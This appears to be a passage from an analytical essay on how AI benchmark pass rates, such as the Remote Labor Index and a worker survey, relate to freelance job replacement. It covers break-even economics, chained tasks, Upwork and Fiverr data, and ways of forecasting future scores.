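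The Center concluded that time horizons don't work for this kind of labour. Some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, are still beyond AI. Others that would take a person hours, such as digital art or coding, take current models minutes. How long a job takes a person depends partly on how fast people draw, type and look things up, but these aren't what slows an AI down.

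GPT-5.5 had only 15 passes to divide into groups and Fable 5 had 38, so the exact shape of the curves is uncertain. A slope as gentle as the survey's could easily go undetected, because at a pass rate near 16%, a tenfold increase in length would lower the rate by fewer than four percentage points. METR's steeper slope should have been easier to detect. If Fable 5 passed 16% of projects of median length (11.5 hours), that slope would imply a pass rate of about 36% on projects lasting a little over an hour and 6% on those lasting nearly three weeks of full-time work. The Center's results are good evidence against a decline that large.

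A time horizon measured on one kind of work can badly mispredict performance on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, almost exactly the length of the median freelance project. It passed 4.17% of the freelance projects, whereas applying the horizon directly would have predicted about half.

### Why 60% and 2.5% can both be right

The survey and the index tested AI from roughly the same period. The newest models in the survey came out in August 2025, and the first results from the index came out that October. Yet the survey reports a pass rate of 60%, while the best score on the index was 2.5%.

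Task length explains very little of the gap between the survey's 60% and the index's 2.5%. On the survey's curve, the score falls by about four percentage points between its median task of 2.75 hours and the index's median of 11.5 hours. The models don't explain the gap either, because 60% is an average over 41 models, some from 2023, while 2.5% is the score of the best agent available. Comparing the survey's best model with that agent would make the gap wider.

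Different standards for passing explain part of the gap between the survey and the index. An answer passes the survey if a manager would accept it, while a deliverable passes the index if it is at least as good as the professional's. The survey's closest equivalent to the index's standard is a pass mark of 8, which gives a pass rate of 49.7%. Even the strictest pass mark gives 27%, more than ten times the index's score. The index's evaluators were probably also stricter than the ratings suggest, because they had the professional's work in front of them, which makes flaws easier to see.

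Most of the gap must therefore come from the work each study included. Mertens and colleagues removed tasks on which a language model would be little help, while Mazeika and colleagues removed writing and other categories of work that AI could already do.

The form of the work matters as much. In the survey, the input is a paragraph and the output is a page or two of text. In one of the index's architecture projects, the client provides a scanned plan, site photographs and measurements, and wants an accurate floor plan, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. A model that can write excellent advice about that bathroom might still be unable to draw it.

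For someone whose job is to write short documents from information already in front of them, 60% is the better guide to what AI could do in 2025, while 2.5% is the better guide for someone who delivers drawings, videos or 3D models. Neither figure estimates how much work AI can do overall. Most jobs mix the two kinds of work, and an office worker who writes a report also has to find the numbers and format the document.

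The index also shows that a flat success–duration curve doesn't guarantee gradual change. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best score rose by 3.3 units of log-odds, compared with 0.41 a year for frontier models in the survey. Better scaffolds account for some of that difference, and the survey ends before most of the rise. Length didn't determine which projects AI could do, so the rise can't have come from AI completing short projects first and long ones later. A flat curve rules out only that pattern. If many projects share an obstacle, an agent that overcomes it may suddenly pass two-hour and 40-hour projects alike.

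## When the acceptance bar is a real economic boundary

An agent that suddenly passes 40-hour projects affects workers only if clients then buy differently. They may do so even if the jump comes entirely from all-or-nothing scoring. A homeowner working without an architect saves the whole fee the first time the AI draws a floor plan with every wall in the right place, so his spending on architects falls all at once even if the AI improved steadily. The number of buyers in his position depends mostly on what an attempt costs, how well they can check it, and whether somebody can repair a failure cheaply.

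### The break-even success rate

Suppose a client needs a job that a freelancer would do for a price H. The client can try an AI first, which costs a for the attempt and c for checking the result. If the work is acceptable, which happens with probability p, the client needs nothing more. If it isn't, the client hires the freelancer after all. The average cost of trying the AI first is

a + c + (1 − p)H

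This is less than H when

p > (a + c) / H

The right-hand side is the break-even success rate. The client pays a + c for every attempt but saves H only when an attempt succeeds, so the savings from the successful attempts have to cover the cost of all of them.

Suppose a job costs $200, the median price on the Remote Labor Index, and checking an attempt costs $20 of the client's time. The client breaks even at a pass rate of 35% (70/200) if the attempt costs $50, or 85% (170/200) if it costs $150. These two costs were the index's spending limits in July 2026, so many real attempts would cost less. At a pass rate of 41.3%, the client would save about $13 per job on average with the $50 attempt and lose about $87 with the $150 one.

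A client who makes this calculation hires a freelancer for every job while the AI's acceptance rate is below the break-even rate. Just above it, the client tries the AI on every job and sends only the failures to freelancers. If the break-even rate is 35%, freelancers lose 35 of every 100 jobs when the AI passes it. If it is 85%, they lose 85 of every 100 all at once, but much later.

A fall in price alone can make a client switch to the AI. If the price of an attempt drops from $150 to $50, the client with a 41.3% pass rate switches even with no gain in quality. A sudden fall in hiring is therefore weak evidence of a sudden improvement in AI. Conversely, a rise in the pass rate from 5% to 30% would not change the choice of a client whose break-even rate is 35%. Even if attempts were free, the break-even rate would be 10%, because somebody has to check the work.

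### Delay, hidden faults and learning

A failed attempt also delays the freelancer's start, which the formula leaves out. If the delay costs the client d, the break-even rate becomes (a + c + d) / (H + d). For the $50 attempt, a delay that costs $40 raises the break-even rate from 35% to about 46%.

Hidden faults matter more. Suppose the client's check misses one bad result in ten, and each miss costs $2,000, perhaps because a builder has followed the faulty plan. A failed attempt then costs $380 on average instead of $200, since nine in ten failures lead to a $200 hire and the tenth to a $2,000 loss. The break-even rate rises to about 66%. If the client can't check the work at all, using the AI is worthwhile only if it succeeds even more often or if a failure costs very little.

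Experience lowers the average pass rate at which a client can save money by trying AI. Suppose a client has 30 logo jobs, on which an AI succeeds 60% of the time, and 70 other jobs, on which it succeeds 3% of the time. The overall success rate is 20%, and trying the AI on everything would lose about $3,000. Trying it only on the logos would save $1,500. A client who knows which jobs work can start long before the average pass rate reaches 35%, as Epoch AI did when it partly automated its basic charts. Clients probably learn this quickly, because a model tends to pass the same task every time or fail it every time. They may then switch to AI one kind of job at a time, even if the benchmark average jumps.

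### Buyers who differ

Buyers don't all have the same break-even rate. The economic historian Paul David used this idea to explain why American farmers were slow to adopt the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine that replaced workers who harvested grain with hand tools. A reaper cost the same however much grain a farmer grew, so it paid only on farms above a certain size. That size fell as wages rose relative to the price of the machine, and the average farm grew. Each farmer made an all-or-nothing choice, but farms passed the break-even size at different times, so the number of reapers could rise gradually. Critics of this account pointed out that neighbours could share a reaper, which would have let small farms adopt it earlier.

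The table applies the same reasoning to the system from the earlier bell-curve example, whose average quality rises by 5 marks per version. In one market, every buyer has a break-even rate of 35%. In the other, break-even rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so a 50% pass rate is high enough for half of the buyers, and half of those buyers' attempts succeed.

| Average quality | Pass rate | Freelance jobs left out of 100, identical buyers | Freelance jobs left out of 100, varied buyers |
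|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.6% | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 2.3% | 100 | 100 |
| 45 | 6.7% | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 15.9% | 100 | 97 |
| 55 | 30.9% | 100 | 90 |
| 60 | 50.0% | 50 | 75 |
| 65 | 69.1% | 31 | 52 |

Hiring halves within a single version if all buyers are identical, but falls over several versions if they differ. Even then, the decline speeds up, because each new version attracts more buyers and succeeds more often for existing ones. Buyers also have different standards, so the same system has a different pass rate for each of them. For example, a client who wants a picture of a ring can switch well before a jeweller who has to cast it.

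### Work that somebody repairs

The formula also assumes that the client discards a failed attempt. If a professional can repair it for a price R, trying the AI first costs a + c + (1 − p)R. With the $50 attempt, this is cheaper than a $200 freelancer whenever R is under $130, even if the AI never clears the bar. The acceptance bar is a sharp boundary only when a repair costs nearly as much as starting again. An architect can correct two misplaced walls much faster than they can draw a new plan, but a 3D model with the wrong geometry may be quicker to rebuild than to fix.

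Clients do pay to have AI work repaired. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese business outlet's review of freelance platforms, reports Upwork's finding that jobs to fix or finish AI output grew 70% in a year. Demand for such work in software and in design was about eight times its 2023 level. In the article's example, a client who would once have hired an illustrator for a whole children's book can now generate the pictures with AI and pay somebody to correct details, unify the style and prepare the pages for printing. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, reports a similar figure from the Guardian, along with freelancers' complaints that clients offer too little for the work.

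These growth rates start from a small base, and neither source gives the share of all jobs that are repairs, but the rates show that partly finished work has a price. Counting contracts can also hide a loss of income. If a client replaces a $200 drawing job with a $100 repair, the number of contracts stays the same but the freelancer earns half as much.

### Slow firms

A homeowner can stop using an architect tomorrow, but a company with a drawing office would have to move staff, change contracts and decide who is responsible for mistakes. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) studied an extreme case, the American telephone company AT&T. Inventors had built mechanical call switching in the 1880s. AT&T began replacing its operators with it only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish, although operators had once made up more than half of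 its workforce. The change was slow because nearly every other part of the business depended on how operators connected calls.

Some occupations may also survive after AI can do most of their tasks. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), an analysis of 921 occupations, gives several reasons. Customers may want to deal with a person, an institution may need a person to hold accountable, or the work may require somebody to be physically present. Lower costs can also raise demand enough for an industry to employ more people. If the price of a logo falls from $200 to $100, for example, some businesses that never paid for logos will start to. The break-even formula leaves out this effect because it treats the number of jobs as fixed.

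### Steps that depend on one another

Dependence between steps slowed AT&T down, but it can also make a change more abrupt once it begins. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a model in which the failure of any one step makes the whole process fail, as *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) explains. He named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, applies the idea to ordinary occupations. A cook who follows most of a recipe, or a programmer whose code partly works, hasn't made anything a customer would accept.

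By the chain formula, the economic value of improving one step depends on how reliable the others are. Suppose a $200 job has two steps and an AI's success rate on the second rises from 50% to 90%. If it succeeds at the first step 20% of the time, its pass rate rises by 8 percentage points, which is worth $16 per job. If it succeeds at the first step 95% of the time, the same improvement is worth $76.

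*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker who can move time between tasks. Suppose a worker has six hours for three tasks, each task's quality equals the hours spent on it, and the product's value is the three qualities multiplied together. Working alone, the worker spends two hours on each task, and the product is worth 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a machine takes over one task with a quality of 1, half as good as the worker's, the worker can spend three hours on each of the others, and the product is worth 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. The firm gains even though the machine is worse than the worker at its task, so comparing human and machine one task at a time gives the wrong answer about whether to automate.

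Gans and Goldfarb conclude that a firm may have to automate several tasks together for any of the automation to be profitable, even when machine quality improves smoothly. They also find that partial automation can raise workers' income, because it makes the remaining tasks more valuable. For the same reason, they expect measures that add up the share of tasks AI can do to overstate job losses. These findings are reassuring only while some task still needs a person. If a worker's income depends on one last task, an AI system that can do that task could eliminate all of it.

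### Chains with a single check

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that the work of checking AI output is another source of abrupt change. In their example, a data scientist chooses a question, finds the data, analyses it, writes a report and presents it. If the AI writes only the report, the data scientist has to check it, and still checks only the report if the AI also finds and analyses the data. A longer chain of AI steps needs no more checking but is less likely to succeed.

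In a simplified example with invented prices, a job has three steps in a row, and each costs $40 by hand. An AI attempt costs $2 per step. A person checks the result at the end of each block of AI steps, and each check costs $30. If the result is wrong, the AI repeats the whole block and the person checks again.

| AI success rate per step | One step by AI ($40 by hand) | All three steps by AI ($120 by hand) |
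|---|---|---|
| 50% | $64 | $288 |
| 60% | $53 | $167 |
| 70% | $46 | $105 |
| 80% | $40 | $70 |
| 90% | $36 | $49 |

At a success rate of 60%, doing all three steps by hand is cheapest. At 70%, a person is still cheaper than the AI on any single step, but giving all three steps to the AI saves $15. An employer who compared costs one step at a time would keep all three people and miss the saving from replacing them with someone who checks the AI's work. Demirer and colleagues conclude more generally that small improvements in AI may have little effect for a long time, until longer chains of AI steps become worthwhile and the best arrangement "shifts abruptly".

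They tested the model on records of which occupational tasks people give to Anthropic's AI and on descriptions of business processes. Steps done by AI were next to each other far more often than expected by chance. AI was also more likely to do similar steps in workflows where it did the neighbouring ones, and it did less of the work in processes where the steps suited to it were scattered. These results support the idea of chains, but they can't show that a firm switched suddenly, because they compare workflows and don't follow any firm over time.

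The prediction also assumes that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking a short one. That is true if the last output shows every earlier mistake, but often it doesn't, as when GPT-5.5 hid a crude 3D model behind an attractive picture of a bathroom. If checking cost $30 for each step in the example, the three-step chain would be cheaper than hand work only above a success rate of about 93%, and the employer would do better to automate the steps one by one.

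### What happened on freelance markets

Freelance markets should show these changes before offices do, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting jobs. WashU Olin's *AI tools cause a decline in freelance work and income* (2023) quotes Xiang Hui, who studied Upwork with two colleagues, as saying that "there is little friction in this marketplace". TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay* reports that, in their first results, writing jobs fell 2% and monthly earnings fell 5.2% within a few months of ChatGPT's release.

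The longest record comes from *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), which covers 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from the start of 2021 to March 2026. Each line of work has an exposure score, the share of its tasks that could be done in half the time or less with a language model, without loss of quality. Legal translation scores 0.80 and photography 0.02. Siddiq and Zhang compared how contracts changed in high-scoring and low-scoring lines of work after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all freelancers equally, such as a weak economy.

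Contracts in the most exposed lines fell 7.0% relative to unexposed ones over the whole period after the release, and 9.6% in the last four quarters. These figures imply a gap of about 6% in the first ten quarters, so the gap opened early and then widened, with no sign of a single collapse in these averages.

Demand in lines of work exposed to AI also moved towards cheaper freelancers, especially in the last year of the data. Siddiq and Zhang think clients may expect AI to make freelancers' output more alike and therefore care less about experience. This shift could slow replacement. If a cheaper freelancer will do the $200 job for $140, the break-even rate for a $50 attempt rises from 35% to 50%.

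The study excludes freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026, some of whom may have lost the most work. It counts contracts, so a job that shrank from making a drawing to repairing one would still count as one contract. It also doesn't track individual clients, and a thousand clients who each stopped buying abruptly, in different months, would produce the same smooth decline as a thousand who each bought a little less.

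Platform data show larger changes. Huxiu reports that Upwork's managers acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. Vollna, a data company that tracks Upwork, found that job posts fell in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, including by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level posts fell 29.3% and all posts fell 19.1%. At the freelance platform Fiverr, the number of active buyers fell 21.9% over a year, while the number of clients with projects above $1,000 rose 13%.

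These are raw declines, and AI is not the only possible cause. Translation has the highest exposure score in Siddiq and Zhang's study, yet its posts fell less than those in IT and networking. Fiverr's numbers look more like a threshold effect, because many clients left while large projects grew. But those clients may have gone to a competitor or run out of money.

The fall in small contracts also seems to contradict the break-even formula, which makes an attempt most attractive when the human is expensive. If attempting and checking still cost $70, a $2,000 job breaks even at a success rate of only 3.5%. But in practice, a client can have a chatbot write a short text for almost nothing and judge it at a glance. A large project costs more to attempt and much more to check, and a hidden fault in it does more damage. Small jobs may also be easier for AI. The projects that agents passed in the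 Remote Labor Index's first round were cheaper than average.

Upwork's small contracts were already shrinking when the best agents passed only about 4% of the index's projects. At that rate, few clients would have gained by paying $50 for an attempt. Most likely, AI had already met the acceptance bar in the writing and similar work that the index leaves out.

AI has also created demand. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports Upwork data in which earnings from AI-related jobs rose 25% in a year while AI replaced simple, repetitive work. According to Huxiu, contracts for generative AI and creative production grew 90% in the year to early 2026, but the average contract paid 13% less, so total spending rose by about 65%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, also finds that demand is shifting, with larger budgets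 and more hours for AI-related projects, which combine skills in new ways. Both companies have an interest in that finding, since OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns its money from freelancers, but the finding is consistent with Fiverr's growth in large projects.

### Steps or a slope

Among employees, the change has been slower. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 American firms. Since ChatGPT's release, employment has grown 1.1% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it has fallen 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Their employment did worse in occupations where people mostly delegate whole tasks to AI, but it had no clear relationship with heavier use of AI as a collaborator. We would expect this if the acceptance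 bar matters most where AI's output replaces a worker's, though a correlation across occupations can't establish that it does.

So far, demand seems to have declined gradually across whole markets, faster for small and entry-level jobs than for large ones. None of these sources tracks individual clients closely enough to show whether each one hired less or stopped hiring. Siddiq and Zhang's data also end in March 2026, before most of the rise in Remote Labor Index scores. A better test would track posts each month through 2027 for one kind of project that AI has only recently begun to pass, such as 3D jewellery models, along with the prices clients offer and the number of posts for repair work.

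## Forecasting labour replacement from pass/fail scores

A jewellery modeller deciding whether to retrain can't wait for another year of job-posting data. She has little evidence besides a pass rate and its short history, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from that history depending on when they looked.

### Comfort from a low score, alarm from a steep one

When the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%, several commentators took it as a sign that AI was far from replacing workers. The subtitle of Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* (2025), published a week after the index, suggested that office automation might be "further off than hype would have you believe". Scale AI, which helped create the index, wrote in its announcement that the data didn't support fears of imminent, widespread automation. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*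 advised readers to mention the result to anyone who predicts that AI will replace all remote workers within five years.

A pass rate of 2.5% was good evidence of what AI could do in October 2025, but poor evidence of what it would do over the next five years. In the earlier bell-curve example, a system that passes 2.3% of tasks is only three equal improvements away from passing 31%. The United Nations University article also mentions that newer models had been climbing steadily in Elo score, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. That climb was a better guide to future change than the 2.5% pass rate.

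Scale AI argued that AI couldn't do the work, and its conclusion about jobs has held up better than that argument. A year later the best score was more than 16 times as high, yet American unemployment in November 2026 was 4.03%, the lowest since January 2025, according to Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026). Something other than AI's failure to complete projects must therefore be protecting most jobs.

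By July 2026, the business newsletter *Show Me the Money* had told managers to measure every month how much AI work their own reviewers would accept, which is good advice. It added that "the level matters far less than the slope". But the slope of a pass rate changes even when the system improves at a constant speed. In the bell-curve example, a manager who extrapolated from the first three versions would underestimate later pass rates, and one who extrapolated from the middle versions would overestimate them.

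On 11 November 2026, two days after the score of 41.3%, Hinchcliffe published a warning of a "labor cliff". He acknowledged that the pattern of the score doubling roughly every three months was visible only in retrospect, and that a score with a ceiling may not keep doubling until 2030. He still called the trend "more than adequate" for extrapolating some major insights. Whether it is adequate depends on which curve the forecaster extends, and the index now has enough history to try several.

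### Forecasting November from July

A backtest is a forecast that uses only the information available at some past date, so that we can compare it with what happened next. Suppose a forecaster on 1 July 2026 wants to predict the best score on 9 November from two scores, the 2.5% that Mazeika and colleagues published on 30 October 2025 and the new 15.8%. The two scores are 244 days apart and the target date is 131 days ahead, so each method adds 54% of the gain between them.

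The simplest method is a straight line. The score rose by 13.3 percentage points, so the forecaster adds 7.1 and gets 23%.

The bell-curve method converts each pass rate into a distance from the acceptance bar. A pass rate of 2.5% puts the average piece of work 1.96 standard deviations below the bar, and 15.8% puts it 1.00 below, a gain of 0.96. A further gain 54% as large would leave the average 0.49 below the bar, which gives a pass rate of 31%.

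On the log-odds scale, which has no floor or ceiling, the score rose from −3.66 to −1.67. Adding 54% of that gain gives −0.60, or a score of 35%. Finally, the forecaster can assume that the score keeps doubling at a constant rate. It grew 6.3-fold in 244 days, doubling every three months, and at that pace it would reach 43%.

| What stays constant | Forecast for 9 November 2026 | Forecast for 2 March 2027 |
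|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained per month | 23% | 29% |
| Gain on the bell-curve scale | 31% | 48% |
| Gain in log-odds | 35% | 58% |
| Doubling time | 43% | 100% |

The reported score was 41.3%, so constant doubling came closest. But it also predicts that AI will pass every project by early March 2027 and more than 100% of them a week later, so the assumption must fail before then. Doubling fits well at low scores because odds and pass rates are almost equal there, so doubling the odds nearly doubles the pass rate. By November that similarity was ending, so the method's success that month is a poor reason to use it for later forecasts.

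The result also depends on a single day, 9 November, when Fable 5.2 came out. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.9%, and people were already using all three in October. The best score on 8 November was therefore 21.3%. The straight line forecast 23% for that day and the doubling method 42%, so the straight line would have been much closer.

The two starting scores are based on six and 38 passes, so chance also affects the forecasts. Allowing for it widens the log-odds forecast to 22–52%, the bell-curve forecast to 20–44% and the straight-line forecast to 16–30%. The reported score falls within the first two ranges but outside the third. One test on one date is therefore evidence against the straight line, but it isn't enough to choose among the other three forecasts.

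The forecaster also had to assume that test conditions would keep improving as they had before. Between October and July, the Center for AI Safety changed the agent scaffold, added a critic and raised the spending limit. If those changes caused a third of the gain in log-odds and the forecaster treated them as a one-off, the forecast would have fallen from 35% to 28%, making it less accurate even though the reasoning was more careful. The November score may also reflect further changes of this kind. Anthropic's table doesn't rule this out, because it gives the effort setting ("high", though another test in the table used a higher one) but not the budget or the scaffold.

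### What the early scores could have told anyone

The July forecaster could use a score well above the floor, whereas a forecaster in the spring had only 2.5% and Claude Opus 4.6's 4.17%. Scale Labs doesn't date the 4.17% score on its leaderboard, but METR had measured Opus 4.6 by March, so 1 March 2026 is a reasonable guess.

From those two scores, the straight-line method predicts 8% for 9 November, the bell-curve method 10%, and the log-odds and doubling methods both 12%. Dating the score to early February raises the highest forecast only to about 18%. All of these forecasts are far below 41.3%, so the choice of method hardly matters.

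The difference between 2.5% and 4.17% is four projects. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, chance alone could make the same true rate of progress look like a small fall or a steep rise. On that assumption, the log-odds forecast for November has a 95% range from 1% to 63%. A forecaster using only the pass rates in the spring could have ruled out little except full automation by November, so the 12% forecast is almost uninformative.

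### Forecasts that people published

People who could use more than the pass rate did better. In Manifold's market *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score by Dec 31*, traders bet play money on the best score of 2026. In February, when no published score had reached 5%, their median estimate was roughly 30%. They thought the most likely single range was 20% to 30%, with a probability of 24%, and they gave about a one-third chance to a score of 40% or above. Presumably they looked at how fast AI was improving elsewhere and guessed that scores on the index would rise too.

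That market counts only official releases from the index's creators. Their leaderboard's top entry is still 15.8%, so the 41.3% that Anthropic reported might not settle the bet. An AI system also counts only if its computing costs no more than paying people to do the same work. The automation rate has no such limit, so an agent that spends $150 making a $50 logo can still pass.

The market copies a question from a survey that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran with AI Digest. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025, from more than 400 people, was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

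Experts' forecasts were less accurate for a harder test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the results came out, newer models had already shown that the experts were substantially underestimating progress. This is consistent with experts seeing a low pass rate and assuming it would rise gradually, though they may have expected slower progress in general.

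Forecasters can make the same mistake with graded measures. The institute later asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times in five. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The median expert gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record of predictions) by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. METR added a stronger model to its results before the survey closed, so some of the forecasts were out of date within weeks.

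A much smaller market, Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?*, put 65% on 2027 in March 2026. It had only seven traders, so it is very weak evidence, but later scores can be used to estimate an answer to the same question. A pass rate of 80% is 1.7 units of log-odds above 41.3%. At the average pace since October 2025, the best score would get there in late May 2027. At half that pace, it would get there in December 2027. In the worker survey by Mertens and colleagues, frontier models gained only 0.41 units a year, a rate that would delay 80% until early 2031. The first two dates fit the market's forecast, but AI has not yet passed most of the index's projects, and the remaining ones may be harder in ways the early ones weren't.

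Using a rate from a different kind of work is risky. If someone had applied the survey's rate of 0.41 a year to the index in October 2025, the forecast for November 2026 would have been under 4%.

### The projection to 2030

The most detailed published forecast of this kind comes from the same survey. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 frontier models will complete 88% to 97% of the survey's text tasks well enough for a manager to accept without edits, depending on how long the tasks take a person. The projection is 85% to 96% for work as good as an average worker's, and 78% to 91% for work better than an average worker's.

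In the third quarter of 2025, frontier models passed a little over 70% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, which is 0.85 in log-odds. If the log-odds rise by 0.41 a year, they will reach 2.7 after four and a half years, a pass rate of about 94%.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of scale. Mertens and colleagues also express recent progress as a gain of about 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and a straight line at that pace would pass 100% before 2030. The log-odds forecast isn't very sensitive to the speed of progress. If models improved at half the measured pace, they would still pass about 85% of tasks. But 15% of tasks would then fail instead of 6%, leaving much more work for whoever has to find and repair the failures.

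Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at its past pace, while computing power, chips and algorithms may all improve more slowly. Calling it an upper bound seems overconfident. The newest models in their study date from August 2025, and METR's estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks that models can complete has since fallen from about seven months to 3.6 months. If progress on text tasks sped up as well, models will exceed the projection before 2030.

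The survey covers only written work, so the kind of task matters more than the speed. An AI that passed 94% of the survey's tasks might still be unable to do a mechanic's repairs.

### A procedure for forecasting

To improve on a curve drawn through two pass rates, a forecaster needs to know how close the failed attempts came to passing. This requires a graded measure of work on the same tasks, such as a rubric score or the time a professional would need to repair the work.

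Graded scores from other tasks are a poor substitute. Anthropic's table lists the Remote Labor Index alongside AA-Briefcase, a knowledge-work test with both a rubric score and an Elo score.

| Model | AA-Briefcase rubric score | AA-Briefcase Elo | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1569 | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 1669 | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1800 | 21.3% |
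| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1785 | 41.3% |

GPT-6 Astra's rubric score is almost ten points below Fable 5.1's, yet it passed more freelance projects. Opus 5.5 has a slightly higher Elo score than Fable 5.2 but passed about half as many projects. Nobody could have derived the jump to a 41.3% pass rate from either the rubric or the Elo scores, although both are supposed to measure professional work.

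Once evaluators have a graded measure on the right tasks, they need to find out how it relates to passing. Suppose they give 200 floor plans a mark out of 100 and separately decide whether a client would accept each one. They find that clients would accept none of the plans with marks below 40, but would accept 5% of those in the 40s, 20% of those in the 50s, 60% of those in the 60s and 90% of those at 70 or above. The table applies these acceptance rates to the marks of an invented system, as they are now and after gains of 10 and 20 marks on every plan.

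| Mark | Share clients accept | Plans with this mark now | After gaining 10 marks | After gaining 20 marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 0% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 40s | 5% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| 50s | 20% | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| 60s | 60% | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| 70 or above | 90% | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| **Pass rate** | | **7.5%** | **21%** | **43%** |

The pass rate goes from 7.5% to 21% to 43% while the marks rise by the same amount each time. A forecaster with only the first two pass rates would predict 34.5% for the third by extending a straight line, or 59% by assuming constant percentage growth. The marks allow a better forecast because the forecaster can see how many plans are just below the point where clients start to accept them.

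The forecast should be a range of dates. Suppose the system has been gaining 10 marks every six months, but a pace of 5 or 15 is also plausible. If a client's break-even success rate, above which trying the AI first saves money, is 35%, the system needs about 16 more marks. It would gain them in about ten months at the usual pace, six or seven months at the fast pace, and about 20 months at the slow pace. Even this wide range is more useful to a draughtsman than "not soon" or "any day now", because he can see that he probably has at least six months but less than three years.

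Cost needs to be forecast separately from the pass rate because it changes the break-even rate. The 35% break-even rate assumes a $200 job, with an attempt costing $50 and checking costing $20. If the cost of an attempt falls to $20, the break-even rate drops to 20%, and the hypothetical system reaches it in under six months at the same rate of improvement.

Attempts don't necessarily get cheaper when tokens do. Anthropic cut the price of output from $50 per million tokens for Fable 5.1 to $40 for Fable 5.2. But a critic lets an agent turn extra spending into better work, so an attempt may use more tokens as their price falls. The best score may come from an attempt that costs much more than an ordinary client would pay, so a forecaster should note the cost of the attempt along with each score. The Center for AI Safety says it plans to study how results change with spending, which would help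 a good deal.

Each new set of results tests the forecast. If the forecaster expects 21% of 240 projects to pass, that is about 50, and anything between 38 and 62 is compatible with the forecast, but 90 is not. Before concluding that progress has sped up, the forecaster should check whether the extra projects had a common obstacle that the new system has overcome, or whether the scaffold, the budget or the judges have changed. If so, it makes more sense to forecast from the new level at the old pace than to extrapolate from the jump.

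Forecasters also need to check how marks relate to acceptance for each new model. A forecast based on the old calibration of the Center's automated judge would have overstated the next two models' pass rates by a factor of two to three.

### From 41% of projects to a number of jobs

Even a perfect forecast of the pass rate is not enough to forecast employment. The Decoder wrote in a July headline that AI could complete 16% of "freelance jobs", which is fair if a job means one commission but misleading if it means a person's livelihood. Getting from the pass rate to employment takes several steps, each of which changes the number. The table shows these steps, with invented figures for everything after the pass rate.

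| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | AI passes 41% of projects like those on the index | 41% of such projects |
| Task coverage | Such projects take up 30% of a designer's hours | 12% of the designer's hours |
| Occupation mix | Occupations like this one make up 10% of all work | 1.2% of all hours |
| Adoption | Half of clients and employers use AI in place of a person | 0.6% of all hours |
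| New demand | Cheaper work brings back a third of the lost hours | 0.4% of all hours |

The table only shows why 41% of projects is not the same as 41% of jobs. The 0.4% is not an estimate, because it depends on invented shares, and doubling each one that can be doubled would make the result several times larger. It also leaves out work, such as writing, that AI could already do before the index existed.

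Task coverage is the share of an occupation's work that resembles the tasks on the test. The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client, and most designers do a lot of that. Anthropic has tried to measure coverage from how people use its models, weighting each task by the models' success rate on it and its importance to the job. By that measure, the models can do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects.

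The effect on pay also depends on which tasks remain. Anthropic calculates that if the model took over every task people already give it, travel agents would lose the complicated planning and be left selling tickets and collecting payments, while property managers would lose the bookkeeping and keep the contract negotiations. Pay could therefore move in opposite directions in two occupations with the same coverage.

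*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic problem that a list of tasks leaves out what connects them, such as judgement, trust and knowledge that workers can't put into words. An AI could pass every task on the list and still be unable to do the job.

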